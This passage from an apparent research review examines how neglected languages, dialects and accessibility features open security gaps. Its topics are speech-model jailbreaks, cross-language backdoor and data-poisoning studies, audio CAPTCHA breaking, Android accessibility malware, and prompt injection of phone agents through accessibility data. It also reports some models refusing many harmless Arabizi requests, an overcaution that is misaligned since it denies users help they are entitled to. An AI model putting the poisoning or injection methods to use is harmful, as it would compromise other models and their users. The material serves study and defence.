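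The higher figure may not apply to Japanese or Arab people speaking English, because a voice program built for Japanese may distort English in ways that no Japanese speaker does. Real recordings suggest a smaller effect. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on harmful requests that 52 researchers at European institutions recorded in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish. In five of the eight models, the difference between native and non-native speakers of English was negligible or not statistically reliable. The strongest effect was in OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which more often gave non-native speakers harmless answers unrelated to their requests, making the service worse for them without helping attackers.

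Even this evidence is limited, because the non-native speakers were all proficient in English, and few took part. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also cites an earlier study in which the speech model SALMONN became noticeably less safe with certain accents. It is safest to conclude that accents affect some models and that artificial voices are a poor way to measure how much.

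The language of a spoken request has a clearer effect on safety. The models in the RedVox test gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, all of which have plenty of training data. Open models also did worse with spoken requests than with typed ones. Developers rarely publish tests that would reveal such gaps. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 speech models and found documented safety tests for 11, and only three of those covered languages other than English.

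*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested generated speech that mixed languages, using the same five languages. Across nine models, the average attack success rate was almost the same for requests in one language (16.4%) as for requests that mixed English with another language (17.0%). It was 20.9% for requests that mixed two languages other than English.

Refusals fell from 81.5% for speech in one language to 69.8% for speech mixing two languages other than English. More than half of the lost refusals became evasive or irrelevant answers, which are of no use to an attacker. The models varied widely. SALMONN was safer with mixed speech, while Mistral's Voxtral answered nearly half of the harmful requests in every condition.

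### Rare subjects

Chemists or specialists in tropical diseases might also fall into a coverage gap if developers trained and tested safeguards mainly on everyday topics, but the evidence for this is thin. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes an AI agent for chemistry that follows principles and guidelines written for the field. When the researchers removed these, the agent's harmlessness scores under jailbreak attempts dropped markedly. This suggests that specialised rules can help, but a general technique that reminds a model to behave safely achieved a perfect score on the same test without chemistry rules.

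Neither result shows that safeguards are weaker in chemistry than elsewhere, because the test contained no everyday requests for comparison. A fair test would pair equally serious requests from common and rare fields, or state the same request in both plain words and specialist notation. It would also need experts to grade the answers, since most graders would mistake a confident but wrong answer about a rare subject for a successful attack. The size of any gap in rare subjects is unknown, as is whether anyone outside the field could use it.

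### Community languages and invented codes

Unlike a dialect, an attacker's made-up cipher is a coverage gap but not a fairness gap, because no community depends on it. Ceccatelli and colleagues also tested speech containing invented words, and the models refused less as the number of these words increased. Classical Chinese belongs with these codes rather than with the dialects because, although people still read it, nobody speaks it in daily life, whereas Shanghainese and Cantonese have millions of speakers.

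Blocking every message in an invented code would hardly affect honest users, but blocking every message in Singlish would shut out the people who write that way. A developer who groups ciphers and dialects as "unusual input" may therefore choose a defence that suits only the ciphers.

Many Arabic speakers type their language in Latin letters, which is called Arabizi. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tested 730 requests converted from standard Arabic into Arabizi and other forms. In Arabizi, refusals of harmful requests fell to 22.9% and 30.0% in two Qwen models and to 43.8% in Fanar. Switching to Egyptian or Levantine dialect generally had a smaller effect than changing the script.

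ALLaM and Llama still refused more of the harmful requests in Arabizi, but they also refused 45.0% and 49.6% of the harmless ones. The conversions were artificial, and reviewers found 8 of 30 sampled Arabizi requests unnatural, invalid or changed in meaning, so the exact figures may not hold for real messages. If they are roughly right, people who type in Arabizi get weak protection from some models, while others refuse many of their harmless requests.

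## Poisoning experiments: neglected training data as a way in

Every experiment so far required someone to prompt the model in Zulu, Singlish or another neglected form. Poisoning the training data removes that requirement, because harmful examples planted in the data for one language can change what a model does in another. The victims may therefore be people who never use the neglected language.

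The planted examples usually pair a *trigger*, such as a word or phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. A model that learns the pairing has a backdoor and behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of English and French models trained with harmless backdoors so that others could study them. The triggers make the models switch languages. The models saw each planted example only once, among trillions of tokens, and still learned the switch reliably. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

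### Data that nobody reads

Much of the training text for small languages comes from programs that collect web pages and guess the language of each. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) had volunteers read samples, usually of 100 lines, from 205 parts of five public collections, each part covering one language or language pair. Fifteen samples had no correct sentences, and in 87 less than half the text was usable. In one collection, only 5% of the English–Javanese sentence pairs were correct. In another, much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

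Averages had hidden these faults, as they hide weak safeguards. In mC4, a collection covering 101 languages, 93% of the sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% were when languages were weighted equally. The volunteers were looking for accidental errors, not sabotage, but developers who overlook a file without one correct sentence would probably also overlook a few hundred planted sentences.

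Such faults are easy to find but harder to remove. In one collection, people who didn't know a language well agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a sentence was acceptable. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran an automatic language filter over one collection, the share of correct Lingala sentences rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter also removed half of the correct ones. A strict filter may therefore protect everyone else while harming the languages with the least text to spare.

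### From Malay–Javanese to Indonesian–English

The audit prompted the first clear demonstration that poison can spread from a neglected language pair to a major one. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained one program to translate between six languages (English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil). They planted 1,024 poisoned sentence pairs in the Malay–Javanese data and left the Indonesian–English data alone. In one illustration, the poisoned data trains the program to translate "teh", the word for tea in both Malay and Indonesian, as "coffee". They then used the program to translate into English Indonesian sentences that contained the triggers, and counted how often the planted word appeared.

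It did so in about 20% of cases. The paper reports the amount of poison as less than 0.01%, and 1,024 pairs are about 0.001% of the 98.78 million in the whole training set.

The 20% overstates how far the harm spread, though. It comes from a version of the attack that placed Indonesian–English sentences in the Malay–Javanese data, so the program saw poisoned examples in the languages under attack. A routine language check removed about half of the poisoned sentences. The poison also lowered the program's Malay–Javanese score on a standard measure of translation quality from 16.0 to 11.2, though the average over all 30 translation directions stayed at 20.6. Wang and colleagues considered this version less practical.

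Poison actually written in Malay and Javanese succeeded in 13% to 14% of the Indonesian–English translations. This rate is the better measure of transfer between languages. This kind of poison was also harder to notice, because most of it passed the language check and the program translated clean text as well as before. Adding more poison raised the success rate in translations from Malay and Indonesian into Javanese but made little difference in the other pairs, so an attacker would gain little more influence over the English translations by adding more.

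The experiment used Malay–Javanese as a stand-in because data for truly low-resource pairs is hard to get. It also covered only six languages, while real translation systems may cover hundreds, and the result doesn't show whether poison would spread more or less among that many.

### Why the effect travels

A multilingual translation program uses one vocabulary and one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all its languages. This sharing helps languages with little data, because the program can apply what it learned from the others. It also gives poison a path. The program estimates the probability of a translated word as

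p(t | s, c, l)

where *t* is the translated word, *s* the source word, *c* the context and *l* a tag that identifies the language. Wang and colleagues suggest that enough poison makes the program rely on *s* and ignore *c* and *l*. It then writes "coffee" whenever it sees "teh", whether the sentence is Malay or Indonesian.

Their experiment with Tamil, which has its own script, supports this explanation. Poison in the Tamil–Javanese data succeeded in nearly 90% of translations from Tamil into Javanese and about 62% of those from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never succeeded from English into Indonesian, because a Tamil trigger doesn't occur in English text. Because the harm could reach only languages that used the trigger word, a neglected language that shares many words with a major one is a better way in than an isolated one.

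The researchers offer no new defence beyond checking data more carefully. Existing defences mostly use a language model to spot suspicious sentences, but good language models rarely exist for low-resource languages. The shortage of text that makes these languages attractive to attackers also makes it hard for developers to build the models they need to defend them.

### Backdoors in general language models

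Chatbots also share parameters across languages, but backdoors do not spread equally well in all of them. In *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models to grade how toxic a text is, with 3.3% of the training data poisoned in one of six languages at a time. A trigger made the models grade neutral text as toxic. The paper reports average success rates from 13.48% to 71.6%, but these include the poisoned language, where the backdoor does not have to transfer. The last column of the table leaves that language out and is calculated from the results for each pair of languages.

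| Model | Average as reported | In the poisoned language | In the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 13.48% | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 18.38% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Gemma | 71.6% | 97.5% | 66.4% |

In Aya, the backdoor rarely worked outside the poisoned language, but in Gemma it spread widely. Its spread in Gemma also depended on which language was poisoned. English poison worked on 92.6% of Hindi texts, while Hindi poison worked on at most 1.8% of texts in any other language. If neglected languages behaved like Hindi in Gemma, poisoning them would rarely affect other languages, but poison in another language could easily affect them. In Llama, however, Hindi poison spread to other languages better than English poison spread to Hindi. None of the six languages tested is low-resource, so the study can't settle which pattern would hold for Javanese or Yoruba.

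Transfer between languages was almost complete in a larger model. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on 5,000 examples in a single language, a fifth of which were poisoned. The trigger, translated into each language, made the models refuse reasonable requests. When the poisoned examples were in Chinese, the trigger worked 88.7% of the time in GPT-3.5 Turbo across 12 languages and 99.7% of the time in GPT-4o. When they were in French, it worked 99.5% of the time in GPT-4o. Backdoors seem to pass between languages more easily in models that are better at connecting languages, the same ability that makes these models useful to speakers of small languages.

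The paper's other main figure, 99% across 26 languages, is weaker evidence of transfer because the requests in that test were still in French or Chinese, and only the answers were in other languages. He and colleagues also poisoned data in two of the world's best-covered languages, and they controlled a fifth of the training examples, far more than someone who can only publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it.

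The researchers tried several defences. A filter that removes suspicious words from requests left the backdoor working in GPT-4o 89.3% of the time after French poisoning and 82.9% after Chinese. Checking the output against a second, unpoisoned model cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% or less in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, but the developer needs to have such a model.

*Minionese* (2026) cites a study in which harmful further training in one language weakened safety in others, though it involved only about 20% of the model's parameters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three defences that act during further training, and none worked for every combination of attack, training method and task.

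### What this says about real training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. This makes poisoning more realistic than the doses above may suggest, because an attacker on the open web controls only a tiny part of a developer's data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

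This makes poisoning more plausible but weakens one argument for targeting a neglected language, which is that a few documents make up a large share of a small collection. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, 250 in English may work just as well. A neglected language then helps the attacker only if its data is checked less carefully. The audit makes that likely, but nobody appears to have compared poisoning through English with poisoning through a neglected language in a real training pipeline.

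Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through such a pipeline. They simulated planting text in web page comments, without altering any live site, and multiplied the probabilities that a page has comments (3.4%), that the text survives extraction from the page (71.9%), and that it passes the developer's filters (5.5%).

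0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. But one of the filters discards text that doesn't look English, so the estimate doesn't apply to Javanese. They suggest, but did not test, that attackers might more easily saturate the web text of a small language with poison, which would endanger groups training models for that language. In that case the harm would fall on the neglected community first and might never reach anyone else.

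Even if poisoned data gets past the filters, its effect must also survive the further training that developers do before releasing a model. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the heaviest dose of poison raised the preference for a planted brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary training to follow instructions. Their poison had no trigger. A backdoor might last longer, because later training would seldom include its trigger. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on this inconclusive, and they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic training from start to finish. The laboratory results therefore show that each step can work, but not that an outsider could complete all of them against a leading developer.

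Publishing training data can help both attackers and auditors. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that an attacker can search open data for languages with little coverage, and that poisoned data is hard to find even when anyone can inspect the dataset. But open data also makes independent audits possible, including the one that found the mislabelled Hawaiian data.

### Bias that needs no planting

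Outsiders can sometimes exploit what a model has already learned. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) got a widely available filter for sexual and violent images to sort photographs of faces as Black or white with up to 86% accuracy. The filter's makers never intended this use, and the researchers changed neither the filter nor its training data. In all 12 runs, white faces ended up in the "unsafe" category, which the researchers say suggests an existing demographic bias but doesn't prove one. They expect fairness audits and retraining to help if the pattern comes from unbalanced training data. Otherwise these measures may do little, since the same technique also worked on a program that reads handwritten digits.

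### The search for a real case

There appear to be no confirmed cases of anyone poisoning a deployed model through a low-resource language. The nearest candidate is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in bulk. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counted more than 15 million of its articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. Laboratory attacks needed only a few hundred documents, but the count does not measure what any model learned from these articles. Some activists also openly want to corrupt training data, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, but this is not evidence that they have succeeded.

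The evidence is better for a related route that bypasses training. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream news coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Thin coverage again made the models vulnerable, but they found these claims by searching the web as they answered, so even a perfect check of their training data would not have prevented the problem.

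## Case reports from accessibility features

Attacks through accessibility features (the parts of software that let disabled people use it) are well documented, unlike poisoning through a neglected language. Researchers have been breaking audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to block bots, since at least 2012. Criminals also steal passwords through the phone services that read the screen aloud.

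### Spoken puzzles on websites

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for automated programs, or bots. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop bots from opening accounts in bulk. Most are visual, so sites added an audio version for blind people, who type the words or numbers they hear over background noise. A bot that can solve the audio version can get in without solving the visual one.

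In 2012, a group at the hacker conference Defcon beat the audio version of Google's reCAPTCHA more than 99% of the time, as Bock, Patel and Hughey recount in *unCaptcha*. Google replaced the words with digits and added noise, but the group rewrote its program and still solved 61%, then 60% after another update. These attacks needed gigabytes of training data, which kept casual attackers out.

In 2017, Bock and colleagues showed that an attacker needed far fewer resources. Their program used free speech-recognition services and ran on one small rented computer. It solved 85.15% of 459 audio challenges from live websites, all of the hardest kind. The recordings lasted about 19 seconds, but the program took only 5.42 seconds on average because Google accepted answers before a person could have finished listening.

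Part of this success came from a rule that probably existed to help human listeners. The program recognised 93.41% of the digits, and Google accepted an answer with one wrong digit out of ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least nine digits right is

0.9341¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9341⁹ × 0.0659 ≈ 86%

which is close to the measured rate. If Google had required all ten digits, the program would have passed about 51% of the time, but people who misheard a single digit would have failed too.

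Bock and colleagues reported the weakness to Google and recommended a wider vocabulary than ten digits. Google switched to spoken phrases, and the test became easier to beat. A notice on the University of Maryland's *unCaptcha* page, dated 28 December 2018, puts the success rate against the new version at about 90%. The researchers had told Google about the problem in June 2018, and Google agreed to publication, according to The Register's *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate*. The rate probably rose because ordinary speech recognition is built for phrases, whereas the 2017 program had struggled with services that mistook single digits for words. In January 2021, The Hacker News (2021) reported that the researcher Nikolai Tschacher could still beat the audio test in over 97% of cases.

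### The people the puzzles were for

Blind people did worse on audio CAPTCHAs than bots did. *Blind and Human* (Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) cites average success rates of 93% for visual CAPTCHAs, which took 9.8 seconds, and 50% for audio ones, which took 51 seconds. One cause is the screen reader, a program many blind people use that speaks the text on the screen. When they type the first character of the answer, the screen reader announces it over the recording, and they miss the next one. In a 2017 survey of 1,792 people with visual impairments, 90% called audio CAPTCHAs somewhat or very difficult.

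Audio CAPTCHAs were hard for both blind and sighted people. In a 2009 study, *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, blind participants solved 43% of audio puzzles on the first try and sighted participants solved 39%. The sighted participants solved nearly 80% of the visual puzzles, an alternative that blind people did not have.

The audio CAPTCHA was therefore a fairness gap that met all four conditions for a risk to everyone: it was weakly protected, gave full access, cost almost nothing to attack, and let bots into sites that other people used.

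### Puzzles and AI that understands speech

In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (January 2026), Ding, Wan and colleagues tested seven audio CAPTCHAs, with 30 puzzles from each. They used three small models that process sound directly and two OpenAI transcription models, whose transcripts they gave to GPT-4o to solve. They tried each model with two kinds of instruction, which gave ten results per CAPTCHA. They also recruited 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired, and gave every puzzle to three of them.

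| CAPTCHA | Solved by AI, lowest to highest result | Puzzles that all three people solved first time |
|---|---|---|
| Geetest (plain spoken numbers) | 93–100% | 100% |
| Google (distorted speech) | 70–97% | 23% |
| Character (count how often a digit occurs) | 17–97% | 50% |
| Math (spoken sums) | 0–63% | 80% |
| MTCaptcha (numbers over music) | 13–47%, or 10–17% with transcription | 80% |
| Arkose Labs (identify sounds) | 3–47% | 77% |
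| Telephone (telephone-quality audio) | 3–30% | 23% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a puzzle counts in the last column only if all three people solved it first time, whereas each AI result comes from a single solver. If everyone had the same chance *q* of solving a Google puzzle, then q³ = 0.23 and *q* is about 62%. The true average would be a little lower if some puzzles were harder than others. Even after this correction, every AI result for Google's puzzles was better than the average person's. The figures also combine blind and sighted people, so they don't show how well blind people did.

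None of the seven CAPTCHAs is secure by the field's stricter standards. Bock and colleagues note that some researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program solves 1% of the puzzles, because a bot can keep trying. The best AI model for each CAPTCHA solved at least 30%, and newer models would probably do better.

Ding and colleagues propose a replacement based on *sine-wave speech*, which reduces a voice to a few whistling tones. People can understand it if they have just heard the same words spoken clearly. In the new puzzle, people hear a clear recording and then choose the whistled version that matches it. Every person solved it on the first try, and the AI models never did. Without the clear recording, people needed more than three attempts on 97% of the puzzles.

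That result is less reliable than it looks. Random guessing from a small set of clips would sometimes be right, so no successes in 300 attempts suggests that the models couldn't handle the format at all. A cruder program that compared loudness solved every puzzle until the researchers changed the recordings to stop it. They did not test a model trained on sine-wave speech, which a determined attacker would build.

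The image version is now weak too. Researchers at ETH Zurich solved Google's image puzzles with 100% accuracy in 2024, according to the United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. If a site kept those puzzles but removed the audio option, it would shut out blind people and hardly slow down a capable bot.

### Services that read the screen and press buttons

A screen reader needs access to what other programs display, and someone who can't use a keyboard needs software that presses buttons for them. Operating systems therefore provide *accessibility services*, which let an assistive program read the screen and act for the user. Ordinary programs can't do this because modern operating systems isolate them from each other to stop, for example, a game from reading a banking app.

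*A11y Attacks* (2014), by Jang, Song and colleagues, presented what they called the first security evaluation of accessibility services on Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android. ("A11y" is short for "accessibility"; 11 is the number of letters omitted.) They assumed that the attacker already had one ordinary program running on the device, and examined what more the attacker could do through accessibility support. They described twelve attacks, eleven of them new, that bypassed existing defences.

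Many of those defences depend on the owner's consent. Before a risky change, the system shows a button and waits for a click. If a program can click on the owner's behalf, it can also give the owner's consent. Jang and colleagues argued that three checks were necessary:

1. The assistive program should check that a command really comes from the user.
2. The operating system should limit which other programs it can control.
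3. Each app should be able to refuse such commands.

They found missing or faulty checks at all three levels. In Ubuntu, for example, the normal copy function refused to copy a password, but the equivalent accessibility function had no such check. They suspected that its developers had not known the relevant security principles or that the newer code had received less review. They concluded that across the four systems "security has received less consideration compared to the other factors", which were compatibility, usability and cost.

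Five years later, *Kindness is a Risky Business* (Diao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined how Android apps used accessibility services. Of 91,605 apps from Google's store, 337 used them, and more than half of those had over a million installations. Developers described only 11 of the 337 as designed for disabled users. The most common purposes were reading notifications and closing other apps to save battery. Diao and colleagues counted any use that didn't help disabled people as misuse, so their count of misuse includes password managers that fill in login forms, which most people would consider harmless.

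They also found three weaknesses in Android's design. It did not restrict what apps could use accessibility services for. An assistive app could not reliably tell which program had sent it a signal. And any app, even one with no special permissions, could send false signals. In one demonstration, a malicious app opened the installer for its own file just as a legitimate app store was about to install something else, and the store's automatic click approved the malicious app's file instead. At least 11 app stores with tens of millions of users were vulnerable to this. In another demonstration, false signals made an app that manages notifications display a fake message from a bank. Google confirmed the findings and paid the researchers a $200 reward.

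### Malware

Criminals mostly take the simpler route of persuading the phone's owner to turn on a malicious app's accessibility service. For *A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive*, Huang, Backes and Bugiel collected 608 Android malware samples from public repositories and found that 55 used an accessibility service. Some logged what people typed, and others granted themselves permissions or installed further apps. *Accessileaks*, a study of the same services, found that enabling one left 72% of the top finance apps and 80% of the top social media apps open to eavesdropping.

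Malware still abuses Android's accessibility service. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) describes two families that the company saw in December 2025. DroidLock uses the service to steal personal data before it demands a ransom, and Albiriox uses it to install itself and give remote attackers control of the phone. Most of the people at risk have no disability.

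Blocking the malware is difficult because it requests the same access as a screen reader. Huang and colleagues compared 57 services from malware with 8 from genuine assistive apps. All 8 assistive services received signals from every app on the phone, and so did 49 of the malicious ones. They concluded that a defence must control what an app does with the information, because the request for access alone does not separate good apps from bad.

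### AI agents that use the same data

Some AI agents operate a phone or browser for their users, and many navigate using data intended for screen readers. This data lists the buttons and text on a screen in a structured form, which a model can process more reliably and with less compute than a picture.

In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether text planted in this data could redirect such agents, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*. The user asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of a grocery list. In most tests, the planted text was an instruction to open the phone's settings and report the software version. The researchers tested two agent programs, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two openly available models.

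| Agent program | With Gemma 4 | With Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use | 75% | 15% |

Little can be concluded about accessibility data in particular from these success rates, because only one of the nine types of attack used text that was hidden from the user and present solely in the accessibility data. Seven used content the user could also see, such as notifications, web pages and notes, and one bypassed the screen altogether. The agents' main weakness was that they treated text they read as instructions, and they would also do this if they read the screen from pictures. Accessibility data adds the possibility that the user can't see the instruction the agent is following.

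Neglecting disabled users can also make agents less useful. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that many websites are not fully accessible because their developers did not put in the extra work. Those sites have incomplete accessibility data, so designers of browser agents have to add screenshots. A button without a label, which used to be a problem mainly for blind visitors, can now confuse anyone's agent. This harms people outside the neglected group by making their agents less reliable, but it gives attackers no obvious way in.

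### Neglect or power

These cases have two causes. In some, developers gave the accessible version less security attention than the standard one. In others, the feature is dangerous because it has to be powerful, and it would remain dangerous even if developers gave it equal attention. Kalysch, Bove and Müller explain in *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* that Android's security depends on keeping apps separate, while accessibility services exist to let one app read and write in another.

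| Weakness | Would equal security attention have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Ubuntu's accessibility function copied passwords that the normal function protected | Yes, by adding the same check |
| Any Android app could send false accessibility signals | Probably, by verifying the sender |
| An approved Android service can read other apps and press their buttons | No, because assistive software needs this ability |
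| Bots solve audio CAPTCHAs | Only for a while, because speech recognition kept improving |
| AI agents obey text hidden in accessibility data | Only in part, because they obey visible text too |

Only the first two cases clearly show neglect. The audio CAPTCHA is mixed. According to Bock and colleagues, Google adopted spoken sentences after researchers broke an earlier version, then apparently dropped them when it introduced a new reCAPTCHA. Dropping that fix looks like neglect, but keeping it would not have protected the test, because bots did even better when Google returned to phrases.

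The malware cases are the most harmful. Android's designers gave disabled people a very capable tool, and criminals wanted it for its capabilities. Because these cases stem more from the tool's power than from neglect, they are weaker evidence than they first seem that treating a minority unfairly endangers everyone.

### Repairs that shut disabled people out

The quickest way to fix a vulnerability in an accessibility feature is to remove the feature. The web standards body W3C reported in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) that Google's reCAPTCHA sometimes refused to provide the audio version and displayed a message that the user's computer might be sending automated queries. This locked blind people out of the site because they could not use the picture version.

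Heavier distortion can have a similar effect. W3C recalls an early test of Hotmail's audio CAPTCHA in which none of four people, all with good hearing, could understand the recording. On phones, developers can mark parts of an app as off limits to accessibility services. Huang and colleagues give the example of a bank that does this to the field for an account number. Malware can ignore the marking and read the number, but a screen reader that respects it can't read the number to a blind customer, so the marking harms honest users, as a chatbot's false refusals do.

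Some people have proposed a register that would exempt disabled people from CAPTCHA puzzles. W3C says disabled people and their organisations usually oppose this strongly because it threatens their privacy and could stigmatise them.

### Repairs that keep disabled people in

In the 2009 study, a new interface let blind participants listen, pause, rewind and type in one place, and their first-try success rate rose from 42.9% to 68.5%. The improvement came from the controls, so it gave speech recognition programs no obvious advantage.

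New kinds of audio puzzle have been less durable. Fanelle and colleagues tested four with 67 visually impaired people, who solved all four faster and more accurately than the standard kind. Ding and colleagues tested two of these in 2026, spoken sums (Math) and counting characters (Character), and AI solved up to 63% and 97% of them respectively. A puzzle that people can solve by ear may now protect a site for only a few years.

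W3C therefore prefers checks that require no puzzle. A site can limit what new accounts may do, or include a hidden form field that only a bot would fill in. A newer version of reCAPTCHA scores visitors on their behaviour, which spares disabled people the test but collects a lot of personal data. A site may still fall back on an old puzzle when the score is unclear.

Jang and colleagues recommended that operating systems have separate permissions for reading the screen and pressing buttons, since a screen reader may need only the first. They also wanted consent prompts that disabled people could answer themselves. A blind user could hear the question and reply with one of two keys that are easy to find by touch. Huang and colleagues went further and divided assistive apps into small parts, with rules for what information could pass between them. An app could then turn a bank balance into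 speech without being able to send it over the Internet. They converted two real apps to this design, but doubted that any single set of rules could allow every helpful use and prevent all abuse.

Google has tried several ways to restrict how apps use Android's accessibility services. In 2017 it threatened to remove apps that used them for anything other than helping disabled people, but relented after developers objected. Since November 2021 it has required many apps to declare how they use the services. Android 16 lets an app mark a screen as sensitive, as Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security* explains. Only apps declared as accessibility tools can read that screen, so blind people keep their access. The protection depends on Google catching malicious apps that falsely declare themselves accessibility tools.

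In March 2026, a test version of Android 17 restricted which apps can use accessibility services when Advanced Protection mode is on. According to The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026), the mode allows only screen readers, Braille programs, and switch or voice control tools, which excludes assistants, automation tools and password managers. The technology site Android Authority found in an earlier test version that the mode also revokes permissions the owner has already granted.

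This keeps the best-known assistive tools working and blocks a common route for malware. It may still exclude some disabled people, because the list is based on the type of app rather than on who needs it. Diao and colleagues noted that automatic clicking can help people with motor impairments, but an automation tool that provides it would stop working. People who rely on such a tool can leave the mode off, since it is optional, but they then lose its protection.

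### How often gaps become vulnerabilities

Researchers write case reports about features that failed. If developers neglected an accessibility feature and no attacker ever found a use for it, there was probably nothing to publish. Case reports therefore can't show how often neglect leads to a vulnerability. Suppose ten neglected features became system-wide vulnerabilities and researchers reported all ten. The reports would be the same whether developers had neglected 20 features in total, a failure rate of one in two, or 2,000, a rate of one in 200.

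The broader studies don't solve this problem. Huang and colleagues found that 55 of 608 malware samples used accessibility services, and Diao and colleagues found that 337 of 91,605 apps did, but neither figure is the share of neglected features that outsiders could exploit. Jang and colleagues searched four operating systems but concentrated on voice control and accessibility libraries because these gave a program the most power. They looked less closely at screen magnifiers and high-contrast displays, which probably offer an attacker much less.

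Case reports also can't show what would have happened without the feature. The CAPTCHA studies show that a bot could pass the audio test, but they don't measure how many real bots did, or how many would otherwise have solved the pictures or paid people to solve them. To estimate how often accessibility features can be exploited, researchers would have to list features before knowing which ones had failed, measure how well each was protected, and record which ones outsiders could exploit. Kreutzer and colleagues did something similar in their audit of web text, which sampled both good and bad collections. Nobody appears to have done this for accessibility features.

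## Tests by governments and developers, and what deployed systems show

Case reports describe only the features that failed. Official tests avoid that problem because the testers choose the languages and questions before they know the results. A group of governments has run such a test in ten languages, and the companies that make the leading models publish some of their own results. Few of these tests cover the languages that developers neglect most.

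### The joint government test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the exercise, and most of the work took place before February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They started with 699 prompts about five kinds of harm: jailbreaking, privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They translated these into more than 6,000 prompts, counting each translation separately.

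The institutes chose languages that their own experts could read. This allowed native speakers to check the translations and grade the answers, but it excluded any language that none of those experts could read. Of the languages tested, Swahili, Telugu and Farsi came closest to being neglected, but each has tens of millions of speakers.

Human graders marked an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did nothing to enable the harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, than in English, but scores in all of them stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English scores. The choice of model could matter more than the language: in Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on one kind of harm.

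These gaps are far smaller than GPT-4's gap between English and Zulu in 2023, but the two tests measured different things. Some of the institutes' prompts were harmless, so a score of 85.1% does not mean attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time. The Cantonese and Farsi versions left out the jailbreaking prompts, which were the hardest for both models, so good results in those two languages partly reflect an easier test.

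### Which harms got through

Both models were best at resisting requests to violate intellectual property and worst at resisting jailbreaking, especially outside English. The test defined "jailbreaking" more narrowly than most studies. The model received a rule, such as an instruction to keep a password secret, followed by text that tried to make it break the rule. In Japanese, these attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% against the other, compared with 26.3% and 23% in English. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which the models' answers differed in content between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29. Both models also scored 8 to 10 points lower in French than in English.

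Japanese, Korean and French all have plenty of training data, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. The practical danger is harder to judge, because many of the rules protected nothing important, such as one against discussing space travel. It was also unclear which instruction the model should follow, because the testers put the rule and the attack in a single message, while the original benchmark had kept them apart.

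The pattern was reversed for privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. Part of that difference is luck, because English is being compared with whichever of several languages scored highest. But it fits the translation experiments in which some models' safeguards were weakest in English.

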